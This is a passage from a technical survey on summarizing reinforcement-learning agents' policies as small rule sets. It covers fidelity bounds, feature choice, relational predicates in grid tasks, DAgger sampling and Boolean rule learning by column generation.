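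LunarLander is only weak evidence for the explosion in rules that the lower bound predicts. At resolution 12 with eight features, n^(d−1) is about 36 million, but the lists had around 300 rules. The learning algorithm also added at most three literals to a rule, while isolating one box in eight dimensions can take 16. The limit on fidelity may therefore come partly from the algorithm. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied a LunarLander network into a decision tree with a limit of 1,024 leaves, and the tree earned 233 points against the network's 149. A policy in a readable format can evidently land the spacecraft, though a tree that large is hardly readable.

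*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes an independent test of resolution, which gave each feature between two and seven levels, such as "low" and "high". Averaged over several environments, the explanations' length score rose from 14.8 at two levels to 21.3 at six. Fidelity was highest at five and six levels. At seven levels, the explanations were slightly shorter, covered fewer situations and had lower fidelity. Finer levels can allow higher fidelity, but only if the algorithm finds enough rules to use them.

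### What a disagreement can cost

Someone choosing a rule count also needs to know what effect the remaining disagreements would have if the rules controlled the agent. The *performance-difference lemma* gives an exact formula for this effect. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

Write V(s) for the return that the surrogate π̂ collects from state s onwards. Write Q(s, a) for the return if the agent takes action a in that state and the surrogate then takes over. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is what the agent gains by taking a before handing over control. The formula is

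$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s} d(s)\, A(s, \pi(s))$$

where d(s) is the share of the network's visits that fall on state s, with later visits discounted by γ like later rewards.

To see why it holds, suppose the surrogate controls a whole run. Then suppose the network makes the first move and the surrogate makes the rest, then the network makes the first two moves, and so on until the network controls the whole run. Each change alters the expected return by the discounted advantage of one network action, so the changes add up to the full gap between the two policies. The advantage is zero in any state where the network and the surrogate choose the same action, so only their disagreements contribute to the gap.

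If no single reward is larger than R_max in either direction, the return from any state lies between −R_max/(1−γ) and R_max/(1−γ). No advantage can then exceed 2R_max/(1−γ). Charging this maximum for every disagreement gives

$$|J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})| \le \frac{2 R_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

with ε measured over the network's discounted visits. One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how many chances the two policies have to disagree. The other reflects how long the consequences can last, since, as *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) points out, a different decision now may lead to a different state next.

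With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is 20,000ε, which equals 200 at 1% disagreement. Every return in such a task lies between −100 and 100, so the returns of two policies can never differ by more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative when disagreement is 1% or more. The same is true for any discount factor once ε reaches 1 − γ.

Getting a useful guarantee from it takes many rules. Guaranteeing a loss of at most one point requires ε to be below 0.005%, which means 5,000 single-feature rules on the diagonal boundary with two features.

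The July 2026 work therefore includes a second bound, the *advantage-gap certificate*, which charges each disagreement what it actually costs:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s \in D} d(s)\, |A(s, \pi(s))|$$

D is the set of states in which the two policies disagree. A disagreement between two equally good routes now adds nothing.

The three-rule summary of the lava grid shows the difference between the certificate and the worst-case bound. Its rules failed in six grids out of ten, and their other disagreements with the network were harmless. In each failing grid, the network's move at the critical cell saves a run that the rules would have lost. With γ = 0.9, each saved run is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the start of the run. The certificate is therefore 0.6 × 0.39, or about 0.23, which equals the true loss. If the disagreements are spread evenly across the ten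 moves, the worst-case bound is about 14, although no return in this task can exceed 1.

The certificate did similarly well for 15 well-trained networks in a small key-and-door world with 16,944 reachable states. The rules' actions differed from the networks' in 5% of discounted visits. The worst-case bound on the difference in return was 994, while the certificate and the true difference were both 0.073. The rules had the higher return because they corrected some of the networks' mistakes.

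The certificate is looser when some disagreements help and others hurt, because it adds up their sizes without letting them cancel. With less well-trained networks, the certificate was 0.739, while the true difference was 0.366. The worst-case bound for those rules was 5,780.

This precision depends on knowing the environment completely. The calculation needs every reachable state and the probability of every transition, and it involves solving a system with one equation per state. In larger tasks people can estimate the same quantities from sample runs, but the result has a margin of error and is not a certificate. People also can't use the certificate to predict the number of rules in advance, because calculating it requires the finished rules.

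A reviewer can also use the same weights with a post-hoc summary to rank the disagreements by severity and look at the most serious ones first.

### Policies that need fewer rules than expected

Some rules and tests can be removed without losing fidelity. When two neighbouring leaves of a decision tree give the same action, the test above them makes no difference, and Ringer and Tokic merge them. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) lists two more kinds of redundant test. One uses a threshold outside the feature's range, such as checking whether a number between 0 and 1 is below −0.1. In the other, an earlier test has already settled the answer, as when a tree checks whether x is at most 0.6 after establishing that it is at most 0.5.

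Facts about the task make more tests unnecessary. A cell that holds a wall cannot also hold lava, so a rule that requires "wall ahead" doesn't need "no lava ahead". Even the 11-rule Acrobot list contains a rule that is never used. Its tenth rule has no conditions and always fires, so the agent never reaches the eleventh.

A summary can also use fewer rules by ignoring states that never occur. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016), a paper on planning under uncertainty with limited energy, gives the example of a 10-by-10 hallway. A straightforward model of it has 3,885 states, but only 2,437 are reachable. It doesn't matter if a summary is wrong about the unreachable ones. Ignoring reachable states that are missing from the log is riskier, because the agent may encounter them after deployment.

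Letting a summary differ from the policy can remove the most rules in states where several actions are about equally good. A network has to pick one of them, and its picks may follow no simple pattern, so an exact summary needs extra rules to reproduce choices that make little difference. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) presents a rule learner that receives a set of equally good actions for each state and may match any of them, which reduced the number of rules in practice.

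Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, show that a slightly worse policy can need a much smaller decision tree. In their slippery maze, each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot to an unintended neighbouring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree at least four tests deep. Another policy, which makes worse moves in one awkward corner, takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more, but needs a tree only two tests deep. In a far larger model with 1.5 million states, they cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

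They also found tasks in which some optimal policy fits in a tree of depth two, but the optimal policy that a standard tool computes does not fit even in a tree of depth five. The need for a deeper tree therefore comes from the particular policy rather than the task.

Only someone who can replace the policy can get all of these savings. Someone summarizing a fixed network can't describe the 13.3-step route if the network takes the 12.8-step one, but they can write "either left or right" where both are safe, as long as the reader knows the rule leaves the choice open. This lowers fidelity in the strict sense, because the summary no longer names one action, but a safety reviewer may lose nothing of interest.

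### Policies that need more

The trade-off between fidelity and rule count is worst when a policy weighs many features against one another and the rules can test them only one at a time. Removing dead rules doesn't help much in that case, because each step of the staircase corrects real mistakes. In the three-feature braking example, each of the 470 rules captures a different corner of the boundary. If the agent mostly visits states near that boundary, ignoring rarely visited states won't shorten the list much either.

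A summary can also easily leave out rare states with large consequences, even though they may need few rules. Ringer and Tokic tried shortening trees by removing the parts that the agent used least, which they expected to matter least. Some of these parts were crucial to the reward, so their algorithm runs the shortened policy and rejects cuts that lower its return too far. Measuring agreement with the network can't replace this check, because a surrogate can have high fidelity and still perform badly, as *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) also reports.

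Suppose γ is 0.99 and a surrogate disagrees with the network in two places. In 10% of discounted visits it picks a slightly slower route, which lowers the return by 0.01 each time. In another 0.1% it fails to brake, which lowers the return by 50. The slower route contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the certificate, and the failure to brake contributes 100 × 0.001 × 50 = 5. An algorithm that maximises fidelity would correct the slower route first because that gains 10 percentage points rather than 0.1, even though correcting the failure to brake would prevent fifty times as much harm.

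If ten unrelated hazards of this kind each need their own rule, covering them all adds ten rules and raises fidelity by one percentage point.

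## Choosing the features the rules are written in

A rule set's *feature vocabulary* is the set of features and predicates its rules can use. It largely determines whether a summary can be both short and faithful. For example, if no feature records ice, a reader can't learn from the rules what the agent does on ice, however many rules there are.

### The highest fidelity a vocabulary allows

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door with it and walk to a goal, and the rules summarizing its behavior can refer only to what is in the cell ahead. When the agent faces the closed door, it opens the door if it has the key and turns away if it doesn't. The rules can't distinguish these two situations, so they give the same action for both and get one of them wrong.

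Call each combination of feature values a *pattern*, z. The best that any rule set can do is to name, for each pattern, the action that the agent takes most often there. The highest reachable fidelity is therefore

$$F_{\max} = \sum_{z} p(z)\, \max_{a}\, p(a \mid z)$$

where p(z) is the share of states that show pattern z and p(a | z) is the share of those states in which the agent takes action a. The table works this out with invented numbers.

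| Cell ahead | Share of states | What the agent does | Share the best rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 70% | forward 60%, left 20%, right 20% | 42% |
| Key | 10% | picks it up every time | 10% |
| Closed door | 12% | opens it 75%, turns right 25% | 9% |
| Wall | 8% | left 50%, right 50% | 4% |

The ceiling on fidelity is 65%, and adding rules will not raise it. Adding the feature "the agent is carrying the key" separates the two situations at the door and raises the ceiling to 68%, assuming the feature makes no difference in the other rows. Also adding a feature that identifies the move towards the agent's next target raises the ceiling to 96.1% if the agent makes that move in 95% of the states with an empty cell or a wall ahead.

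Adding a feature never lowers the ceiling on fidelity, because the rules don't have to use it. A useful set of features has a high ceiling that a few rules can reach. A high ceiling alone is easy to get. For example, if every state has its own serial number and the rules can test it, each pattern contains a single state and the ceiling is 100%, but the summary is then a complete listing of the agent's behaviour.

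*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) proves the same limit for rule lists that choose between two labels. If several observations satisfy the same conditions but have different labels, every list misclassifies at least those with the less common label. The paper's algorithm uses this limit to save time by abandoning a partial list once no completion of it could beat the best list found so far. The limit depends on the conditions the algorithm may use, which can be fewer than the features allow. An algorithm that discards conditions because they apply to too few cases may be unable to distinguish two states that the features could have told apart.

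Anyone with a log of the agent's behaviour can estimate the ceiling on fidelity before extracting any rules, by grouping the states by feature pattern and counting how often the agent takes each action in each group. This estimate is too high when many patterns occur only once, because a pattern seen once has only one action. Choosing the most common action for each pattern in one half of the log and checking it on the other half is safer. Patterns in which the agent takes different actions are also worth reading individually, because each may point to a missing feature.

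If nobody can find the missing feature, the summary can leave those patterns out. For this kind of reason, *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) uses rules as partial surrogates, which describe only part of a policy. In the example, once the features include carrying the key, rules about the key and the door alone would always be right but would cover only 22% of states.

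### Local features

Hand-made local features describe what is close to the agent, such as the six nearby cells that McCarthy and colleagues used for the lava grid. A reader can check these features against a picture, but they leave out anything farther away and what the agent was doing a moment ago.

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) give an example from Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. In one task the robot climbs a staircase. When it can see only the cells around it, a state on the way up can look identical to a state on the way down. The researchers added the robot's last action to its observations, which distinguishes the two states.

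With that addition, they trained small neural networks on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids. The networks earned a perfect return in four of five tasks. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks given the whole grid had earned 0.01 or less on the large grids in all five tasks, while short programs written in a language of local tests had earned a perfect return in two. Those researchers took such results as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the inputs each received. A robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

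Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the success to the combination of few inputs and a simple network. A more complicated network with a memory also saw only the nearby cells, but it did badly, sometimes even on the small grids.

### Relational predicates and the key-and-door world

A *relational predicate* describes a relation between objects, such as "the key is to the left of the agent". Some predicates also return a value that the rule can use, so "If direction D leads towards the key, move in direction D" covers all four directions in one rule. Rules about absolute positions can't do this, because comparing the key's column with the agent's column involves two features. Rules that test one coordinate at a time have to build up the comparison column by column, as in the staircase in the braking example.

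*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the source of the resolution theorem, tested relational rules on two tasks. The rules form a rule list in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which a rule is called a clause.

The first task, KeyDoor, has two rooms, each four cells high, separated by a wall with one locked door. The left room is three cells wide and contains the agent and the key. The right room is two cells wide and contains the goal. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the key or operate the door. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The positions of the agent, key, door and goal vary, which gives 16,944 reachable states. Garrido-Merchán calculated the advantage-gap certificate exactly for these states.

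The algorithm starts from a table of all these states and the network's preferred action in each. To grow a rule, it picks an action and adds at most three literals. It favours rules that apply to many of the states the network visits (*coverage*) and that match the network's action in most of those states (*precision*). It then sets aside the states that the rule handles and grows another rule for the rest. A final rule with no conditions gives the most common remaining action. The method is greedy, so it takes the best rule available at each step without checking whether a different early rule would have made the whole list shorter.

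Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks until their preferred actions solved at least 95% of cases. For each network, the algorithm produced six rules that always reached the goal and earned the best possible return, 0.8122.

Another 15 networks were trained for less time and played much worse. Rules copied from them had an average return of 0.603 over the middle half of the runs. A second program then tried adding, reordering and deleting rules, and kept a change only if it raised the exact return. After at most two changes, 14 of the 15 lists reached the best possible return and the other had a return of 0.8108. The edited rules were better controllers but slightly less accurate summaries of the networks, because their actions differed from the networks' preferred actions in 31.5% of discounted visits, up from 29.2% before editing.

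Using readable terms also made it possible to find faults by reading the rules. Garrido-Merchán showed three of the poor lists to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key had an extra condition about the door, which stranded an agent standing beside the door without the key. It proposed four changes in all, which brought the three lists to the best possible return. The program that tried changes at random had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per list to reach the same return. Three lists and one interactive session are not much evidence, but a fault like this would be very hard to find in a network's weights.

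### From an 8×8 grid to a 16×16 grid

The second task, DoorKey, comes from a collection of small grid tasks called MiniGrid. It has the same plot, except that the agent turns and moves forward instead of moving in compass directions. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 networks on 8×8 grids, extracted rules from them on that size only, and ran the rules on smaller and larger grids. One of the resulting lists reads as follows in plain words:

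1. If there is a path to the goal, take the next step along it.
2. If facing the key, pick it up.
3. If facing the door and carrying the key, operate the door.
4. If facing the door, operate the door.
5. If there is a path to the key, take the next step along it.
6. If there is a path to the door, take the next step along it.
7. If the cell ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, operate the door.

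The third rule is redundant, since the fourth gives the same action whenever the third would. The fourth looks like a mistake, because an agent facing the locked door without the key would try the door, stay in the same state and try again forever, unless the definition of "facing the door" excludes this case. The lists' high returns suggest that the case is either rare or excluded.

For comparison, Garrido-Merchán also copied each network into four decision trees, two using the same relational features as the rules and two using absolute coordinates. The returns below are averages over the middle half of the runs, and the sizes are medians.

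| Policy | Features | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | relational | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 rules |
| Ordinary tree | relational | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER tree | relational | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| Ordinary tree | coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER tree | coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |
| Network | its own inputs | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |

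Trees with relational features did as well on the new grid sizes as the rule list did, so the rule list's performance there came from its features rather than its if-then format. A coordinate test like "the agent's column is at least 5" refers to a different part of the room once the grid changes size. The coordinate trees were already weak on the 8×8 grid, despite having more than 20 times as many leaves as the relational trees. Switching to relational features made the summary both shorter and better, which pruning the coordinate trees could not have done.

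The rule list had the lowest fidelity of the relational summaries, agreeing with the network in 90.7% of states on the 8×8 grid, compared with about 98.7% for the relational trees. Garrido-Merchán concludes that fidelity is the wrong measure for this task, because the rules take short paths as the network does, even though they don't match it at every step. That is reasonable if the rules will replace the network, but a tree with 14 or 17 leaves may well be the better summary for someone reviewing the network itself.

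### How simple are nine rules?

The short phrase "take the next step along the path" stands for a *breadth-first search*, which explores the grid outwards one step at a time, going around walls and the locked door, until it finds a shortest path. In KeyDoor, the program with its definitions and search is 133 lines long, and the rules are only a small part of it. Much of the complexity has moved from the rules into a term that the reader must trust.

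Some tasks need a calculation like this wherever it is written. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with so few walls that an agent can't solve it by following one. A neural network with memory had an average return of about 0.1 in this maze. FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, produced its own breadth-first search and solved the maze at every size tested. The program worked only if the agent could jump between distant cells while searching, so a robot couldn't follow it step by step as a policy. The result still suggests that a path-finding agent will be hard to describe in a few local rules unless one of the terms stands for finding a path.

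If a rule count ignores the vocabulary, anyone can make it look good by choosing convenient predicates. For example, if the rules may use the predicate "the network would turn left" and a similar one for every other action, then one rule per action copies any policy perfectly, but the reader learns nothing. The navigation predicate is much better because its meaning doesn't depend on the network, and the network could have failed to match it.

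A complicated predicate is acceptable if readers already know what it means and someone has tested it separately. Most people can trace a shortest path on a picture of a small grid without knowing how the search algorithm works. An unfamiliar term would burden readers more, as the invented concepts did in the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues.

Testing the predicate means running it on many layouts, including some with no path or two equally short ones, and comparing its answers with independently calculated paths. Garrido-Merchán checked that the Prolog program chose the same actions as a reference version in every reachable KeyDoor state and in at least 500 sampled DoorKey states. Such tests catch programming errors, but they don't show that readers understand the term as its author meant it. In KeyDoor, "move towards the goal" means taking the next step on an open path, so the rule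 never applies while the door is locked. Readers could easily take it to mean moving in a straight line, and would then expect the agent to walk into the wall.

The problem is worse when the predicate contains the behavior that the reviewer wants to check. Suppose someone summarizes the lava agent with the rule "take the next step along the path to the goal", and the search that finds the path avoids lava. The rule then describes an agent that never enters lava, whether or not the network does, because the person who wrote the search made it avoid lava. If the network steps into lava in two states out of a thousand and otherwise follows the path, the rule has 99.8% fidelity but hides the two mistakes the reviewer most needs to find.

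One remedy is to leave lava out of the search and make it a literal, so that the rules have to cover the case where the next step on the path is lava. Another is to keep the predicate but measure its agreement with the network separately in the states next to lava.

### Features without names

Taking the features from the network itself avoids writing predicates by hand and solves the problem of look-alike states. A network calculates its action from the values in its last hidden layer, so two states with identical values there have the same preferred action, and the ceiling on fidelity is 100%. Rounding the values or keeping only some of them can lower that ceiling. But a reader can't understand a rule such as "if feature 7 is above 0.4, turn left" without knowing what feature 7 responds to, and the sixteen network features used in ReShap have the same problem.

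A feature may need more than a name to be useful in an explanation. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, Davoodi and Komeili (2021) explained which features of a situation made it risky for an agent. They found that a feature helped only if it was *actionable*, meaning that a person could think of actions that would change it in a fairly predictable way. For a simulated two-legged robot, the angle and speed of a leg joint were actionable, but the body's tilt and vertical speed hardly were. Where a task has no actionable features, they recommend constructing some from its existing features.

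Feature 7 fails this test until someone works out what changes it. A team could look at states where the feature's value is high, guess that it means "close to the door" and rewrite the rule in those words. The rewritten rule would need its own fidelity check, because the guess may fit the feature only some of the time.

### Larger tasks and language models

Garrido-Merchán's rules matched the network's performance on 16×16 DoorKey grids but fell short on LunarLander, which has only eight features, so the number of states poorly predicts which tasks the method can handle. Someone also has to write a new vocabulary for each task, and the algorithm can't invent a predicate that the vocabulary's author left out. There are few other attempts to compare with. In a survey, Saulières found only two works that copy networks into rules and another 12 that learn a policy as fuzzy or logical rules from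 the start.

Agents built on language models are a harder case, because their inputs are conversations, documents and the output of other programs, with no fixed list of features. If the rules can refer to the exact text, the summary can become a list of individual inputs, since nearly every input is different. Rules that use only a few properties can treat very different inputs as the same. For example, a rule that checks only whether the input mentions deletion can't distinguish "delete the temporary files" from "don't delete anything". Someone also has to decide whether a property such as "the user has given permission" holds in each case. If those judgements are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect yes-or-no rule based on that property will appear to be wrong in 5% of cases.

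A search of preprints since January 2025 found no work that extracts a rule summary from a language-model agent, but the search was too narrow to establish that none exists.

The closest result was *Pando* (2026), a study of whether interpretability methods work on models that don't explain themselves. The researchers trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. The correct decisions followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of the fields, so even the largest tree amounts to at most 16 rules with four literals each. *Pando* doesn't claim that the models store their policies as trees. Because the researchers knew which rule each model had been taught, they could check whether a method recovered it, but the study doesn't address how to choose the vocabulary, since the fields were supplied.

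Researchers have also used language models to explain agents' actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees to imitate agents, then had a language model describe in plain words the path through the tree that led to a given action. The agents played grid games and *Pacman*, and their states already came with features that a tree could test.

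Someone reviewing a language-model agent today could start with one narrow decision, such as whether it asks before deleting a file. They could label a few properties by hand in several hundred logged cases and calculate the highest fidelity that rules written in those properties could reach. If that ceiling is low, the cases with the same labels but different actions are worth reading in full.

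## Extracting a small Boolean rule set, step by step

Once someone has chosen the features, an algorithm can generate the rules. McCarthy and colleagues did this for the lava grid in four steps. They trained the agent, ran it on grids it had not seen, recorded the features and the agent's action at every move, and fitted a model whose rules predict the action from the features and serve as the summary.

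### Which states to record

McCarthy and colleagues recorded only the states the agent reached by itself. This suits a description of ordinary behaviour, because each kind of state is weighted by how often the agent meets it. But a good agent rarely gets into trouble, so the log has few examples of what it does when that happens.

The states the agent itself visits are a worse choice of examples if the rules will control the agent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). A copy that makes one mistake may end up in a state the original never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. If the copy errs in a share ε of the original's states, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T moves, rather than Tε. With ten moves per run and ε = 1%, the worst case is an average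 of one mistake per run, instead of one every ten runs.

Their remedy is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the training loop behind the rule lists for CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. Applied to rules, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record its action in each state, and fit a first set of rules.
2. Let the rules control the agent and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up the action that the network would take in each of those states.
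4. Add these states and actions to the log, and fit new rules to the whole log.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the rule set that performs best on fresh runs.

In the early rounds, the network can take some of the moves in step 2, so that a poor first set of rules doesn't fill the log with irrelevant states.

Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, the best of these copies loses at most about uTε more reward than the original, plus an amount that does not grow with T. Here ε is the lowest average disagreement that any single copy could achieve over all the states visited during the loop, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original takes over straight afterwards. If the network can recover from a mistake within a few moves, u is small, but u can be large if a mistake is irreversible, such as stepping into lava. The proof doesn't guarantee that ε is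 small, and a tight limit on the number of rules can keep it high however many rounds the loop runs.

For a post-hoc summary, DAgger can waste some of a small rule set's few rules, because it fits them to states that the rules' own mistakes lead to. The network stays in control and never reaches many of those states. But reviewers often ask what the agent would do in an unusual situation, and the rules aren't a reliable guide to that if the log contains nothing like it. One compromise is to fit the rules both to states the network reaches and to states the rules' mistakes lead to, and report fidelity separately for each.

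A third option is to record states close to the point where the agent changes its mind. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) argues that an agent in a complex environment may seldom act near its decision boundaries, so rules learned from its own visits don't show where they are. The method generates states near the boundary and fits a decision tree to them. For an agent driving on a highway, it gives two example rules based on the time to collision on each side and ahead:

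- If the time is below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right, go right.
- If the time is below 10.48 on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right, go left.

When the times are 5 on the left, 4 ahead and 3 on the right, both rules match but give opposite actions. The branches of a decision tree cannot overlap, so the printed rules are presumably missing some conditions.

Old runs can also distort the log. *AutoDOViz* (2023), a tool for training agents on business problems, has users choose the range of episodes from which it extracts rules. More episodes make the rules more accurate, but the early ones may date from before the agent had finished learning.

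### What the rule learner minimises

McCarthy and colleagues used the rule learner from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). It separates two classes, such as turning and moving forward, using an OR of ANDs, also called *disjunctive normal form*. Each AND is a *clause*, a group of literals that must all hold. The model predicts a turn if at least one clause matches and a forward move otherwise. In McCarthy and colleagues' two-clause example, the agent turns if there is lava ahead, or if there is a wall ahead and the cell to the left is empty.

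A clause costs one plus its number of literals. The first clause in the example has one literal and costs 2. The second has two literals and costs 3, so the rule set costs 5. The user sets a limit C on the total cost, which would have to be at least 5 to allow this rule set. (This C is a number the user picks, unlike C(f).)

Tic-tac-toe is a good check on the arithmetic. It has eight winning lines of three squares, so describing a win takes eight clauses with a complexity of 4 each, or 32 in total. On a dataset of finished boards, Dash and colleagues report an average complexity of exactly 32 and 100% accuracy on boards held back from training, so the algorithm very probably found the eight lines.

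The algorithm chooses clauses by solving an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \sum_{i \in P} \xi_i + \sum_{i \in Z} \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i + \sum_{k \in K_i} w_k \ge 1 \ \text{ for } i \in P, \qquad \sum_{k} c_k w_k \le C, \qquad w_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

P is the set of recorded states in which the agent turned, and Z is the set in which it moved forward. K_i contains the clauses that match state i. The unknown w_k equals 1 if clause k is in the rule set and 0 if it isn't, and c_k is the clause's complexity. The first constraint makes ξ_i equal 1 when the agent turned in state i but no chosen clause matches that state, so the first sum counts missed turns. The second sum counts false alarms.

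A false alarm counts once for every clause that matches it, because correcting the prediction would mean removing all of those clauses. The total, called the *Hamming loss*, can therefore be higher than the number of wrong predictions. A later version of the work, *Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, examines how well this loss works as a proxy for the error rate and adds constraints that keep error rates similar for different groups of people. The same kind of constraint might stop a policy summary from being much less accurate beside lava than elsewhere.

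The invented log of 100 states behind the three-rule lava summary shows the effect of C. The agent turns in 43 of them: 20 with lava ahead, 12 with a wall ahead, eight with the goal to the left and three scattered ones. Suppose the groups don't overlap, each of the first three needs only one literal to identify it without false alarms, and each scattered turn needs its own four-literal clause.

| Limit C | Best rule set | Missed turns |
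|---|---|---|
| 2 | lava ahead | 23 |
| 4 | lava ahead, or wall ahead | 11 |
| 6 | lava ahead, or wall ahead, or goal to the left | 3 |
| 21 | the same, plus three clauses of four literals | 0 |

The first 40 turns cost 6 units, and the last three cost another 15.

### Adding only the clauses that help

The integer programme needs one unknown for every possible clause. With six cells that can each hold four things, a clause either ignores a cell or requires one particular content, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 clauses. If clauses may also use tests such as "not lava", there are more than 11 million different ones. *Column generation* avoids listing them all. It starts with a few clauses and adds only those that could improve the solution:

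1. Solve an easier version of the problem with the current clauses, in which the solution may include a fraction of a clause.
2. Calculate two kinds of price from the solution. The price μ_i is how much the loss would fall if turn i no longer needed a matching clause, and λ is how much it would fall if C rose by one.
3. Search for the missing clause with the lowest *reduced cost*, which is λ times the clause's cost, plus the number of forward moves it matches, minus the prices of the turns it matches.
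4. If the reduced cost is negative, add the clause and go back to step 1. If no missing clause has a negative reduced cost, stop and choose whole clauses from those collected so far.

Suppose the complexity limit C is 5 and the algorithm starts with the clauses "lava ahead" and "goal to the left". Their total complexity is 4, and they leave 15 turns unmatched. Part of the limit is unused, so λ is 0, and each unmatched turn has a dual value of 1. The clause "wall ahead" matches 12 of those turns and no forward moves. Its reduced cost is −12, so the algorithm adds it.

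The three clauses have a total complexity of 6, which exceeds C, so the easier version of the problem includes all of the lava and wall clauses but only half of the goal clause. Its loss is 3 + 4 = 7. Raising C by one would allow the other half of the goal clause and lower the loss by 4, so λ is now 4. A four-literal clause for one of the scattered turns has a complexity of 5 and a reduced cost of 5 × 4 − 1 = 19, so the algorithm leaves it out.

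If no other clause has a negative reduced cost, the algorithm then chooses whole clauses. The best choice is "lava ahead" and "wall ahead", with a loss of 11. The loss of 7 from the easier problem is a lower bound for every rule set with complexity at most 5, including those with clauses the algorithm never generated. No such rule set can therefore reduce the loss by more than 4, a kind of guarantee that few heuristic rule learners can offer.

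This guarantee holds only if the search in step 3 finishes. Dash and colleagues had to set time limits for datasets with more than a couple of thousand recorded states, and for the largest datasets they also searched random samples of the states and features. A log of 1,500 lava-grid episodes probably contains more than a couple of thousand states.

The tests used 15 standard datasets, none of which involved an agent. On seven, the algorithm gave a better trade-off between accuracy and simplicity than three recent alternatives, each of which did best on at most two. RIPPER, an older rule learner built for accuracy, was about as accurate but often needed longer rules. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, both were right about 90% of the time, but the average complexity of the rule sets was 9.9 for the new algorithm and 56.4 for RIPPER. Small rule sets were not enough for every dataset.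 On census income data, the version tuned for accuracy had an average complexity of 88.

### The version in the toolkit

McCarthy and colleagues ran the algorithm through AIX360, an open-source collection of explanation methods, whose version differs from the published one. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which introduces the toolkit, explains that the integer programme needs a solver that is often too expensive. AIX360 replaces it with *beam search*, which builds clauses one literal at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each stage. Beam search can miss a clause that would help, so the original guarantee no longer holds. On the same 15 datasets, the lighter version gave worse trade-offs on average than the full one but better ones than the earlier methods. *rulelearn*, a smaller package that grew out of AIX360, also contains this "Light Edition".

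The lighter version also replaces the limit C with a penalty of λ₀ for each clause and λ₁ for each literal, added to the share of states the rules get wrong. In the AIX360 toolkit's documentation, *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers* gives 0.001 as the default for both.

With these defaults, a clause with one literal adds a penalty of 0.002, so it must correct more than 0.2% of the recorded states to be worth including. In a log of 10,000 states, that means more than 20 states. If the agent does something dangerous in 15 of them, the learner will not add a separate rule for that behaviour. But in the log of 100 states, correcting one state reduces the error by 0.01 and a four-literal clause adds a penalty of only 0.005, so the defaults favour adding all three clauses for the scattered turns. Anyone who wants a summary of a certain size therefore has to try several penalties, and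 some sizes may never come up. McCarthy and colleagues don't report which penalties they used.

Nair, one of McCarthy's co-authors, describes other weaknesses of the method in a blog post, *Model explanations via column generation*. The clauses are sensitive to the choice of C. If one class is much rarer than the other, the user has to rebalance the data first. When two features are closely correlated, he expects the method to pick one of them arbitrarily, which could mislead a reader about what the agent responds to. When he tried the method on tic-tac-toe, it found almost all the rules of the game, but it missed the diagonals and included some superfluous rules.

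### The rules for the lava grid

McCarthy and colleagues trained the agent three times from different random starting points and ran each resulting network on 500 new grids, for a total of 1,500 episodes. The networks reached the goal in 97% of the episodes. In the rest, they stepped into lava or got stuck until time ran out. The features were the contents of the six nearby cells, read directly from the program that runs the grid.

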